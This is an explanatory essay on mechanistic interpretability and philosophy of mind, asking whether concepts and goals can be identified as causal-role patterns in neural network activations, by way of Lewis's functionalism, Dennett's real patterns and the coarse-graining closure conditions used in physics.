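# Whether concepts and goals can be identified as causal-role patterns in neural network activations

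## Activations, causal roles and the question of identification

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its developers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of fixed numbers that govern the arithmetic, but does not record what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying what happens between input and output. Its researchers report finding concepts inside networks, and sometimes models of the world, goals or agents. These reports rely on an idea from the philosophy of mind, that an inner state counts as a concept or a goal because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. Judging the reports first requires knowing what researchers examine inside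 a network.

### Activations as points in a space

A network consists of units arranged in layers. On a given input, each unit produces one number, called its activation. The activations of a layer with 4,096 units form a list of 4,096 numbers, called a vector. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, three specify a point in a room, and these 4,096 specify a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the activation space. Lengths and angles in this space are calculated with the same formulas as on paper.

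In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the layers all work on one shared vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the arithmetic. Leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to

h(k) = h(k−1) + a(k) + m(k)

Here h(k) is the shared vector after layer k. The layer's attention part produces a(k), which brings in information from other words in the input, and a second part produces m(k) by processing each word's vector separately. Each layer adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to another of the same length, so the successive vectors all lie in the same space. If the network has 32 layers, the vectors for one word form a path of 33 points, from the starting vector h(0) to h(32), from which the network predicts the next word. A ten-word sentence gives ten such paths (counting one vector per word),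 which affect one another through attention.

A direction is a line through this space, specified by a vector φ of length 1. An activation vector h extends along this line by φ·h, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. For example, with three units instead of 4,096, if h is (2, 1, 0) and φ is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then φ·h is 1.2 + 0.8, or 2. Several directions span a subspace, a flat region such as a plane.

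Reading a property out of a network's activations means finding a direction or subspace that predicts it. A researcher might run a few thousand film reviews through the network, record the vectors at one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If the probe also correctly classifies reviews it wasn't trained on, sentiment is decodable at that layer.

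Researchers can alter activations as easily as they read them. In the small example, adding 3φ to h gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), which raises the component along φ from 2 to 5. Subtracting 2φ from h gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), which reduces that component to 0 and removes whatever the direction carried. Researchers can also replace the component with its value from another input, which is called an interchange intervention. If the vector for a second review has a component of 4 along φ, adding 2φ to h gives it the same value without changing anything at right angles to φ. After any of these changes, the network runs on from the altered vector, and the researcher observes the effect on the output.

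One reason to study directions rather than individual units is that many units respond to several unrelated things. Early work studied units one at a time and ran into this problem, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Another reason is that the arithmetic of a transformer's shared vector doesn't favor any of the 4,096 axes, so there is little reason to expect a property to line up with one of them.

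### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis that networks encode properties in directions or linear subspaces is the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues give it two core claims. A network combines several properties by adding their vectors, and the intensity of a property shows in the length of its vector. In symbols,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ belongs to one property and each α measures how strongly that property is present on the input. On the strong version of the hypothesis this holds for every property the network uses, on the weak version only for some.

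In the best-known illustration, from 2013, researchers noticed that a network's vector for "king" minus its vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male to female. People have disputed how far such regularities extend ever since. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The hypothesis is still widely used. They counted 612 papers that mention it by name, 447 of them from 2025 alone, and many of those assume it is true to justify a method.

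Neural networks do not represent every property linearly. Some transformers place the days of the week on a circle, which refutes the claim that each property has a single direction. The circle is still compatible with the weaker claim that each property has a linear subspace, because it lies in a plane. One older type of network encodes an item's position in a sequence in concentric layers, which are harder to reconcile with even the weaker claim.

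By contrast, Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that the property in question was not among the "some". They propose that each claim specify one network, one place in it, one property and one range of inputs. The property is then linearly represented if some linear formula, Wh + b, predicts it from the activations h with an average error below a threshold fixed in advance.

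The literature often conflates whether a property is linearly decodable with whether the network uses it in producing its output. A probe tests only decodability, so testing use requires an intervention. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also distinguishes three senses of *linear*: being readable by a simple probe, being steerable along a direction, and being a sum of directions. A network could have the first without the second. A claim that sentiment is linear in a network should therefore specify which of these was tested, and where.

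### States with a causal role

A probe's ability to read a property from a direction in a network's activations shows only that the direction correlates with the property. Calling the direction the network's *concept* of that property also makes a claim about what kind of state it is. Functionalism is a theory of what makes a state the kind it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that whether something is a thought, a desire or a pain depends on the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not on its internal constitution.

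In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, the philosopher David Lewis (1966) uses the example of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically brings about, and that typically makes the lock open when someone pulls gently. People can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. This lock contains a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. Because the lined-up slots have the causes and effects that define being unlocked, they *are* the unlocked state in this lock. A lock that worked by magnets could be in the same state without having any slots.

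The word "typically" matters in this definition because Lewis allowed for a few exceptions. A lock that has rusted shut, for example, may still be unlocked. Networks need the same allowance, since hardly any intervention on them works every time. Lewis also allowed states to be defined partly in terms of one another, which is necessary because many states have no characteristic effect on their own. For example, believing that it will rain makes people take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry.

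A state's causal role in a network consists of its causes upstream and its effects downstream. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the common view that a state represents something when these causes and effects are suitable. The field's usual term, "feature", blurs two things that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish using philosophers' terms. The *vehicle* is the thing inside the network, such as a direction at layer 15, and the *content* is what it stands for, such as the favourable tone of a review. A researcher can identify either one correctly and still be wrong about the other.

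According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*, objectors generally charge that the theory counts too many things as having mental states. The same objection applies to identifying concepts and goals in neural networks. If causal roles are easy to fill, researchers will find them wherever they look. Some critics also say that a system could fill every causal role and still feel nothing, but that objection concerns sensation, and researchers can find a direction for the tone of film reviews without taking a side on it.

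What, then, would it take for a network to have one of the four things that people claim to find?

Barez and colleagues define a *concept* as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. On a causal-role account, a network has the concept of a financial bank if some pattern in its activations occurs when a text is about such banks, but not when "bank" means the side of a river, and causes the network to continue the text accordingly.

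A *world-model* is an internal structure that the network uses and whose parts and relations match those of some domain. The relations distinguish it from a mere collection of concepts. Suppose a network has a separate state for every station of a metro. It has a world-model of the metro only if the relations among those states also match the connections among the stations, and if the network uses those relations, for instance to complete a route that was not in its training data.

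Goals are harder to identify. Here, a *goal* is a state that combines with the network's information about its circumstances to produce whatever outputs tend to bring about a certain outcome. If the circumstances change, the outputs should change while the outcome stays the same. If someone alters the state, the outputs should tend to produce a different outcome. A fixed habit fails the first test, even if its results are useful.

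An *agent* is a system, or part of one, in which goals and a world-model together select actions over time. Anyone who claims to have found an agent also has to specify its boundaries. It might be the whole network, part of the network, or a character in whose voice the network is writing. The claim is also subject to every doubt about the agent's goals and world-model.

### Two questions in one

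Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, described two ways a definition by causal role can fail. Nothing may fit the role, or more than one thing may. He imagined a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, then tells who met whom and who fired the shots. The listeners know X, Y and Z only as the people who did these things. If no three people did them, the story is false and the names refer to nobody. Lewis was inclined to say the same if two different trios fit the story equally well, because a role with two occupants has no single occupant for a name to refer to. Exactly one trio must therefore fit the story, although Lewis accepted a near fit if it was near enough and no other trio came equally near.

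The claim that a network contains a certain concept or goal likewise divides into two questions. The first is whether some pattern in the activations fits the role, at least nearly. The second is whether that pattern is there in a way that its rivals are not.

Two descriptions of the same thing can be compatible, as when the lined-up slots of the bicycle lock are also described as an arrangement of atoms. A rival description either picks out a different pattern in the same network that fills the same role about as well, or gives the same pattern a different role that it fills about as well. For example, a direction that seemed to represent a favourable review may instead represent the presence of words like "wonderful", and nobody would notice the difference on ordinary reviews.

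Some would drop the second question. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and recommend judging decompositions by how well they serve understanding, prediction and intervention. This is surely right for descriptions at different levels of detail, but it is harder to accept for rival descriptions at the same level. If "the network pursues A" and "the network pursues B" both fit everything observed so far but predict different actions in some new situation, then anyone who wants to know what the network will do there has no way to choose between them.

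Knowing every value in a neural network does not tell researchers which groupings of those values are states of the network and which are merely groupings. In neuroscience, it is reasonable to hope that better instruments will settle such questions, because nobody can record every neuron of a working brain, but artificial networks can already be measured in full. Geiger and colleagues open with a thought experiment in which scientists can record a brain at any level of detail and intervene on it with unlimited precision. They then observe that researchers are often in this position with artificial networks, limited only by computing power.

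Suppose a network receives a number of apples and a number of oranges, copies the first into unit 1 and the second into unit 2, and outputs their sum. On one account, it stores the two numbers separately and then adds them. On another, it already represents the total, as unit 1 plus unit 2, along with a difference, unit 1 minus unit 2, that it never uses. Both accounts are exact, and each translates into the other without loss. They predict the same output under any intervention on the two units, so no further experiment on this network can favour either. If a later step acted on each unit separately, for example by capping its value at ten, that would be a reason to prefer the apples-and-oranges account. The shared vector of a transformer provides no such reason, because nothing in it singles out the individual units.

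In practice, rival descriptions rarely fit equally well, and experiments eliminate many of them. Choosing among those that still fit requires a standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list. Another standard, causal abstraction, is whether interventions on a simple causal model and the corresponding interventions on the network have corresponding effects. Neither standard has settled the argument, and Barez and colleagues still list whether to expect a single correct description of a mechanism or accept several as one of the field's open questions.

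## Dennett's account of when a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a middle position on whether beliefs exist. Philosophers tend to assume that beliefs must either exist, like viruses, or not exist, like banshees. But people predict one another remarkably well by attributing beliefs and desires, and they could not do this if there were no pattern in what people do. Dennett therefore asks what makes a pattern real, starting with one much simpler than a belief.

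### A bar code with errors

Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, his program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, but random noise changed some of the dots. One frame is nearly perfect, two others have 25% noise, and the last has so much noise that no bars are visible.

Suppose someone wants to send a friend an exact copy of one of these frames. The sender could report each dot in turn as black or white. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and works for any frame. The sender could also give the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, even if nobody has found that description yet. He adapted the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin,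 who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the series itself specifies it.

The cost of listing the exceptions is easy to calculate. If each dot independently has a probability p of being the wrong colour, the most efficient list takes on average 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p), the binary entropy, measures how uncertain the answer to a yes-or-no question is. It is 0 if the answer is certain and 1 if both answers are equally likely. At 1% noise, about nine of the 900 dots are wrong. Encoding takes about 6.6 bits for each wrong dot and 0.014 bits for each of the other 891, or about 73 bits in total.

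| Dots in the wrong colour | Bits needed to list them | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The message must also include the rule for the bars. If the rule takes 50 bits, the whole description of a frame with 25% noise takes 780 bits, so the bar code is still real there. At about 36% noise, the rule takes as many bits as it saves, and at 50% no pattern remains. Dennett therefore resisted saying that his last frame contains an invisible bar code, even though the same program produced it.

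Whether a pattern is real also depends on how much data there is. At 40% noise, using the rule to describe one frame saves only 26 bits, which is fewer than it takes to state the rule. Using it for ten such frames saves 261 bits, and the rule has to be stated only once, so the bar code is real in the ten frames together but not in any one of them alone.

Dennett requires a system of description to be general, which rules out the shortcut of naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. A system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long, no shorter than a dot-by-dot description.

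### Gliders and a game of chess

Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, one rule determines each cell's next state. If exactly two of its neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

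Some arrangements of cells last. Four in a square never change, and three in a row alternate between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five cells that after four ticks has the same shape again, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells are fixed places on the grid, but anyone watching sees an object travel across it and can predict that after a hundred ticks it will be 25 cells further on, without applying the rule to a single cell. The prediction holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as an eater, another arrangement, which can destroy a glider in four ticks.

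In principle, people can build a computer out of gliders, eaters and similar parts. It could run any program, including one that plays chess against itself. By one estimate, a self-copying version would take up 10 trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across.

Someone could predict without error what this enormous arrangement will do by applying the rule to every cell at every tick. Dennett called this the physical stance. From the design stance, they would treat the arrangement as a computer and work out its next state from its program. From the *intentional stance*, they would treat it as a chess player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and ask what move such a player would make. Taking the intentional stance towards anything means predicting it by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. These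 predictions sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but they take a moment's thought instead of calculations for trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

The chess description saves the work of calculating what will happen on the grid, though it gives less detail and is sometimes wrong. Brevity alone doesn't explain this advantage, because the starting grid and the rule are already a complete description of everything that will ever happen there.

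### Two bettors

How many errors are worth accepting depends on what someone wants the pattern for. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bar code and expects a high rate of error. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that betting on the bar code takes much less work than Brown's system, so Jones can place more bets and is getting just as rich.

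Suppose Jones's error rate is 25%, so the full description takes 780 bits, as before. Brown's exceptions take only 258 bits, but if Brown's complicated rule takes another 600, the total is 858. Both descriptions are shorter than the bit map, so both patterns are real. Like Jones, scientists accept some error in exchange for a simpler rule when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday calculations, although Einstein's is more accurate.

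Dennett then had Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella, by each attributing a set of beliefs and desires to her. The two sets are broadly similar but differ on some points, and on one occasion Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can count this as one of the failures he always expected, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order for dinner. If both do well over the long run, and neither can learn anything from the failures, Dennett held that no deeper fact would settle which of them had described Ella's real beliefs. Her behaviour could contain two conflicting patterns that are equally real.

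Dennett did not accept every interpretation. He thought that someone loses the argument by insisting that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded, because some fantasy made her take the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and so on. He also admitted that in the last seconds the details would have favoured Brown. But using those details means leaving the intentional stance for a lower level, which both bettors had agreed to ignore for the sake of practical prediction. This answer is more convincing for people than for artificial networks, where anyone with enough computing power can examine the lower-level details.

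Dennett had earlier made a similar point about machines. Two people may agree on everything a device will do and still disagree about which program it is running, because each counts as errors some of what the other counts as correct. He thought the question of which program it is really running has no answer. For example, a network that gives correct sums up to 1,000 and incorrect ones after that could be described as an adder that makes mistakes or as a device that computes some other function perfectly.

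### Behaviour or brain

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a much stricter standard for the reality of beliefs. He thought beliefs are formulas written in the brain in a "language of thought", so the pattern that people dimly see in one another's behaviour must also exist, more clearly, in the brain. Dennett called this "industrial-strength" realism. On this view, people are like the program that printed the frames, in which a perfect bar code existed before noise spoiled it.

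To show that such a pattern can arise in other ways, Dennett made a second set of frames. He scattered black dots around five centres, densely near each centre and thinly further out. He then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the frame and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step specified an edge. He suggested that beliefs may look sharp-edged for a similar reason. People report their states in separate words, which makes the states seem more definite than they are.

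Three other philosophers stood at different distances from this view:

- Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett agreed that a description of the brain would predict much of what talk of beliefs treats as noise, but doubted that anyone could afford to use it.
- Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett objected that the scales never lead to different predictions, whereas Jones and Brown disagreed about whether Ella would live. He traced this difference after John Haugeland, another philosopher, had pointed out that Davidson was more of a realist than he was.
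- Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of its beholders. Dennett replied that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

Dennett found the pattern of belief in behaviour and did not require any matching structure in the brain. A researcher who looks for a network's goal among its activations is setting a standard closer to Fodor's. If the search fails, the network may still have the goal in Dennett's sense, provided that attributing the goal predicts its outputs well. A successful search would identify an internal structure that Dennett's account does not require.

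Beliefs, as Dennett understands them, can still have effects. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the sign's colour affects the crowd less than changing its meaning. Dennett took this to show that the beliefs the sign produces have causal power, which experimenters can test by varying one thing at a time. On his account, a belief can have a causal role even if no single place in the brain fills that role.

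Researchers can also apply the compression test to activations directly. If a few dozen directions are enough to reconstruct a layer's 4,096 numbers almost exactly, the activations contain a real pattern, but the test doesn't show whether that pattern has anything to do with a belief or a goal.

### Whether real patterns are too cheap

If any saving at all makes a pattern real, there may be far too many real patterns. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that if any pattern is real, then all are. Any set of data is the sum of a pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea. The Earth's rotation raises the sea at the equator about 20 kilometres above its level at the poles. Uneven gravity puts the sea around Iceland about 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka, and sea level differs by 0.2 metres between the two ends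 of the Panama Canal. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise. But one can subtract any series of numbers from the data, and McAllister concludes that every series is a real pattern, because whatever one subtracts must have had some cause in the world.

Dennett's test is stricter than this suggests. Most series of 900 dots take about 900 bits to state, so subtracting one of them from a frame does not shorten the frame's description. Under any fixed system of description, fewer than one in a thousand of possible frames can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short descriptions. McAllister also rejects successful prediction as a test. He argues that a pattern that fits new data less well is still present, with more noise, and that any limit on noise is arbitrary. But a limit of 50% is not arbitrary, because at that level someone betting on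 the bar code does no better than chance.

McAllister's argument against compression is harder to answer. Suppose that a single thing causes pattern P, while pattern Q has no cause of its own. An experimenter could change the other influences on the data so that Q compresses the data better than P does. The best compression is therefore not a reliable guide to causes. Dennett could accept this, since he had argued that quite different processes can produce similar bars. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which mechanism inside a network produces its answers.

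Another worry is that this account makes a pattern's reality depend on the observer. Dennett called a pattern "by definition" a candidate for recognition, and noted that the bars would vanish from view if someone wrote the same 900 bits in another notation. But he added that the pattern would still be there, and that creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people miss. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) treats how far a given program compresses a string of digits as a mathematical fact, but says that how much detail to give up and how much effort to spend depend on the user.

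This fact is still relative to a language, because a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. For general-purpose languages, the difference is at most the length of a program that translates between them. That length hardly matters for a very long record, but it could determine whether a frame of 900 dots counts as having a pattern. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse discussed this problem in 2021. Researchers who describe a network in terms of features they have chosen face a version of it, since their choice of features affects which descriptions are short.

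There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description. In practice, people compare candidates by adding the length of each rule to the number of bits needed to correct its errors. This method can only find the best of the descriptions that someone has thought of. Gładziejewski illustrates the method with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit per error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 12 bits, 2 for the rule and 10 for errors. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 10 bits, 8 for the rule and 2 for errors. Copying out the whole string takes 16. The second rule has the lowest total of the three, but the list omits the rule of repeating "01101110" twice, which gives the string exactly and takes only 8 bits.

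In 2007, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to limit how many patterns count as real. On their definition, quoted by McAllister, a real pattern must support predictions about cases not yet observed, and no other real pattern may support the same predictions with less computation. By this standard, making money would not be enough to show that Jones and Brown were both right. McAllister objects that the definition allows only one real pattern in any set of data, which is too few, as the example of the sea shows.

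A later proposal by Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, is more useful for neural networks. He argues that scientists accept something as real when several independent kinds of evidence point to it. The last doubters accepted atoms once quite different methods had given the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. He considers the Game of Life a misleading example because nobody can detect a glider except by looking at the cells. For a direction in a network, independent evidence might come from probes, interventions and new kinds of input.

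### Grammar as a real pattern

Linguists have recently disputed what Dennett's account implies for networks that learn to predict text. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that grammatical structure is a real pattern in such networks. One of their examples is GPT-2, an early text-predicting network from OpenAI. Given openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", it assigned the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in all cases with a plural subject and 79% of cases with a singular one. People get about 85% of such sentences right.

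They expect the processes behind this behaviour to be messy and to match notions like "grammatical subject" only loosely, but they think discarding the notion for that reason would be a mistake. They also argue that a network trained to predict the next word needs a compact summary of the text so far, and that this summary will include grammar if grammar is a real regularity. Dennett imagined aliens who predict from atomic physics that a person will walk to a coffee shop, without knowing that the person wants coffee. An explanation of verb agreement that never mentioned subjects would be cumbersome in the same way as the aliens' prediction.

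Two of the 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article focused on real patterns. In one, the philosopher Raphaël Millière considered the notion of a "real pattern" too liberal, because many stable statistical regularities qualify. A linguistic theory usually describes an algorithm, a particular series of steps and inner states, and different algorithms can produce similar sentences. He wants researchers to find out which algorithm a network uses by checking whether interchange interventions change the output as a given algorithm predicts. In such a test, researchers look inside the network for the states that a theory describes, which Dennett's account of belief never required.

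In the other commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman asked whether the patterns are supposed to be in what speakers produce or in their minds. They also thought that Futrell and Mahowald might have reversed Dennett's example. In the Game of Life, complicated objects emerge from a simple underlying rule. By analogy, the messy statistics might emerge from formal grammar.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answered that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to that belief. A pattern can be real and explain things without matching any single mechanism. They welcomed Millière's experiments but expected less clear-cut results, and warned that an overly flexible method can find structure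 that isn't there.

Their answer is faithful to Dennett. But if "grammatical subject" can be a real pattern in a network's sentences whatever happens inside the network, then researchers can't infer from the pattern's being real where to look for it in the activations, or whether it is there at all.

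## Coarse-graining: when many low-level states count as one

To find a state such as "grammatical subject" inside a network, we have to say which activation vectors count as instances of it. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activation vector, so many vectors must count as the same state. A coarse-graining is a map p that assigns each low-level state x a higher-level state p(x), usually assigning the same one to many values of x. Temperature, for example, is a coarse-graining of the motions of molecules.

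Maps that group many low-level states into one are easy to invent. Someone could sort activation vectors by whether the seventh decimal place of the first number is odd, but no law relates whether a vector is "odd" to what happens next in the network.

### The closure condition

Suppose that f takes each low-level state to the next one. A coarse-graining is *closed* if there is also a higher-level update F such that

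p(f(x)) = F(p(x)) for every x

The left side runs the system for one step and then applies p to find the higher-level state of the result. The right side applies p to the starting state and then uses F to predict the next higher-level state from that alone. If the two sides always agree, someone who knows only the current higher-level state can predict the next one and those that follow. In other words, two states that p puts in the same group must always lead to states that are also in the same group.

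Suppose a system has six states, 0 to 5, and f(x) = x + 2 modulo 6, so counting restarts at 0 after 5.

| State | Next state | Sorted by odd and even | Sorted into low (0–2) and high (3–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | even → even | low → low |
| 1 | 3 | odd → odd | low → high |
| 2 | 4 | even → even | low → high |
| 3 | 5 | odd → odd | high → high |
| 4 | 0 | even → even | high → low |
| 5 | 1 | odd → odd | high → low |

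Sorting the states into odd and even meets the condition, with an F that maps odd to odd and even to even. Sorting them into low and high fails because 0 and 1 are both low, but 0 leads to a low state and 1 to a high one, and F can map "low" to only one of these.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for closed coarse-grainings in relatives of the Game of Life. Their cells form a single row, and each cell's next colour, black or white, depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. This allows 256 rules. They replaced each block of N cells with one cell and checked whether the new row followed a rule of its own when it took one step for every N steps of the original. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules and suspected they failed on the other 16 only because they lacked computing power.

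One success was rule 146, which produces a pattern that looks random. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with a black cell if all three were black, and with a white cell otherwise. The new row follows a much simpler rule: a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so a black stretch shrinks steadily from any side that borders white.

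The details this map discards still affect how the original row evolves. Changing a cell inside a white block can alter an ever wider area of the pattern, yet the blocks keep the same colours as long as the change doesn't turn that block entirely black. A higher-level state can therefore follow exact laws even in a system that is very sensitive to small changes.

### Noise and near misses

In a system with some randomness, F gives probabilities instead of a single next state. The condition is then that any two low-level states in the same group must have the same chance of leading to any given group. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues illustrate this in *Software in the natural world* (2024) with a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, may move to the other chamber. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion possible arrangements, but only 41 possible counts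 of molecules on the left. If 30 are on the left, the chance of choosing one of them is 75%, whichever 30 they are, so the current count is enough to determine the probabilities of the next count.

Most coarse-grainings fail the condition, but some fail by less than others. In the six-state system, the best guess is that "low" is followed by "high" and "high" by "low", which is right for four of the six states. A more general measure is how much information the exact state adds to the current label when predicting the next one. If all six states are equally likely, predicting whether the next state is low or high takes one bit of information, and the exact state supplies 0.92 bits that the current label does not. With the labels "odd" and "even", the exact state adds nothing. Dennett's gliders are nearly closed in this sense, since their law fails only when something gets in the way.

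If a set of variables isn't closed, adding more can sometimes close it. In the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, each atom interacts equally with all the others, so the overall magnetisation is closed. In the Ising model, atoms interact only with their neighbours, so how the magnetisation changes also depends on the atoms' arrangement. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) describes a method that trains a neural network to find extra variables that form a closed set with the magnetisation.

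### What makes a macrostate

Physicists call the higher-level states of a gas or a magnet macrostates, and have long disagreed about whether these belong to the physical system or merely reflect what people don't know about it. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that macrostates depend partly on the observer and partly on the system. They mock the view that macrostates merely reflect ignorance, which they say means that an ice cube melts because someone has become ignorant enough of it.

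An observer starts with some quantities to measure and predict. If their present values predict the future less well than their whole history does, the observer divides the states more finely. For example, the position of a particle moving at constant speed doesn't determine its next position, but position and velocity together do. The observer also merges states when distinguishing them doesn't improve the prediction. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so recording which end points up adds nothing. Shalizi and Moore define good macrostates as the coarsest division at which this process can stop, and show that there is only one such division for a given choice of quantities.

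In the six-state system, the number of macrostates needed depends on that choice. An observer who wants to predict odd and even needs only two. If the observer wants to predict low and high instead, the observations repeat either "low, low, high" or "low, high, high". Any three in a row identify the exact state, because each of the six states has a different future sequence of lows and highs. This observer therefore needs six macrostates, so coarse-graining doesn't reduce the number of states.

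Shalizi and Moore also compare levels by the share of the information in a state that helps to predict the future. They estimate that specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87%, help to predict its energy a millisecond later. Specifying the state of every molecule takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of these help to predict the molecules' state even a nanosecond later. They call a higher level *emergent* if this share is larger than at the lower level.

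For a neural network, choosing what to measure means choosing which part of its behaviour to explain. Someone who wants to predict only whether a network will call a review favourable may need far fewer macrostates than someone who wants to predict its exact words. Once they have chosen the behaviour, the network's weights and inputs determine which distinctions they need.

### Computational closure

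Rosas and colleagues compare higher-level processes to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. To define this independence for systems that nobody designed, they use the smallest machine that can predict a process as well as its full history allows. Each state of this machine groups together all the histories that give the same probabilities for what follows.

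A coarse-grained process has its own machine, built from its history. The coarse-graining is *computationally closed* if each state of this machine can be formed by merging states of the low-level machine. A poor choice of coarse-graining can badly violate this condition. In one example, a system with three states has a machine with only two, but the machine of the coarse-grained process has infinitely many, because predictions depend on how long the process has stayed in its current state.

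A related condition, *informational closure*, is that the low-level details don't improve predictions made from the higher level's own history. Rosas and colleagues proved that any grouping of present states that meets this condition is also computationally closed, but that the reverse doesn't hold. For example, suppose that states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal chance, and that states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal chance. Call 1 and 2 "A", and 3 and 4 "B". If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin tosses. The sequence's machine has a single state, so the coarse-graining is computationally closed. But it isn't informationally closed, because anyone who knew the exact state could predict the next letter every time.

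Their example closest to interpretability is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which each unit is on (1) or off (−1) and the network tends to settle into one of several stored patterns. The overlap between the network's current state and a stored pattern is the component of the activation vector along that pattern's direction, scaled to range from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

Suppose a network of four units stores the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The states (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, 1) both have an overlap of 0.5 with each pattern. Both states give the four units the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, so each possible next state is as likely from one as from the other. In general, the input to each unit depends on the current state only through the overlaps, so a network of a thousand units with five stored patterns has an exact description in five numbers. The formula that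 sets the weights of a Hopfield network guarantees this result, but nothing guarantees it for a network whose weights come from training.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that a higher level can have *more* causal power than the level beneath it. He measures causal power by effective information, which is the number of bits a system's current state provides about its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) explains that the measure is high when each state has a predictable successor and different states have different successors. When a coarse-grained description scores higher than the original, Hoel calls this *causal emergence*. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he searches all possible groupings for the one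 with the highest score.

In a system with eight states, suppose each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always leads to itself. The system's effective information is 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7, or about 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, compares this kind of gain to how a good code reduces errors on a noisy line.

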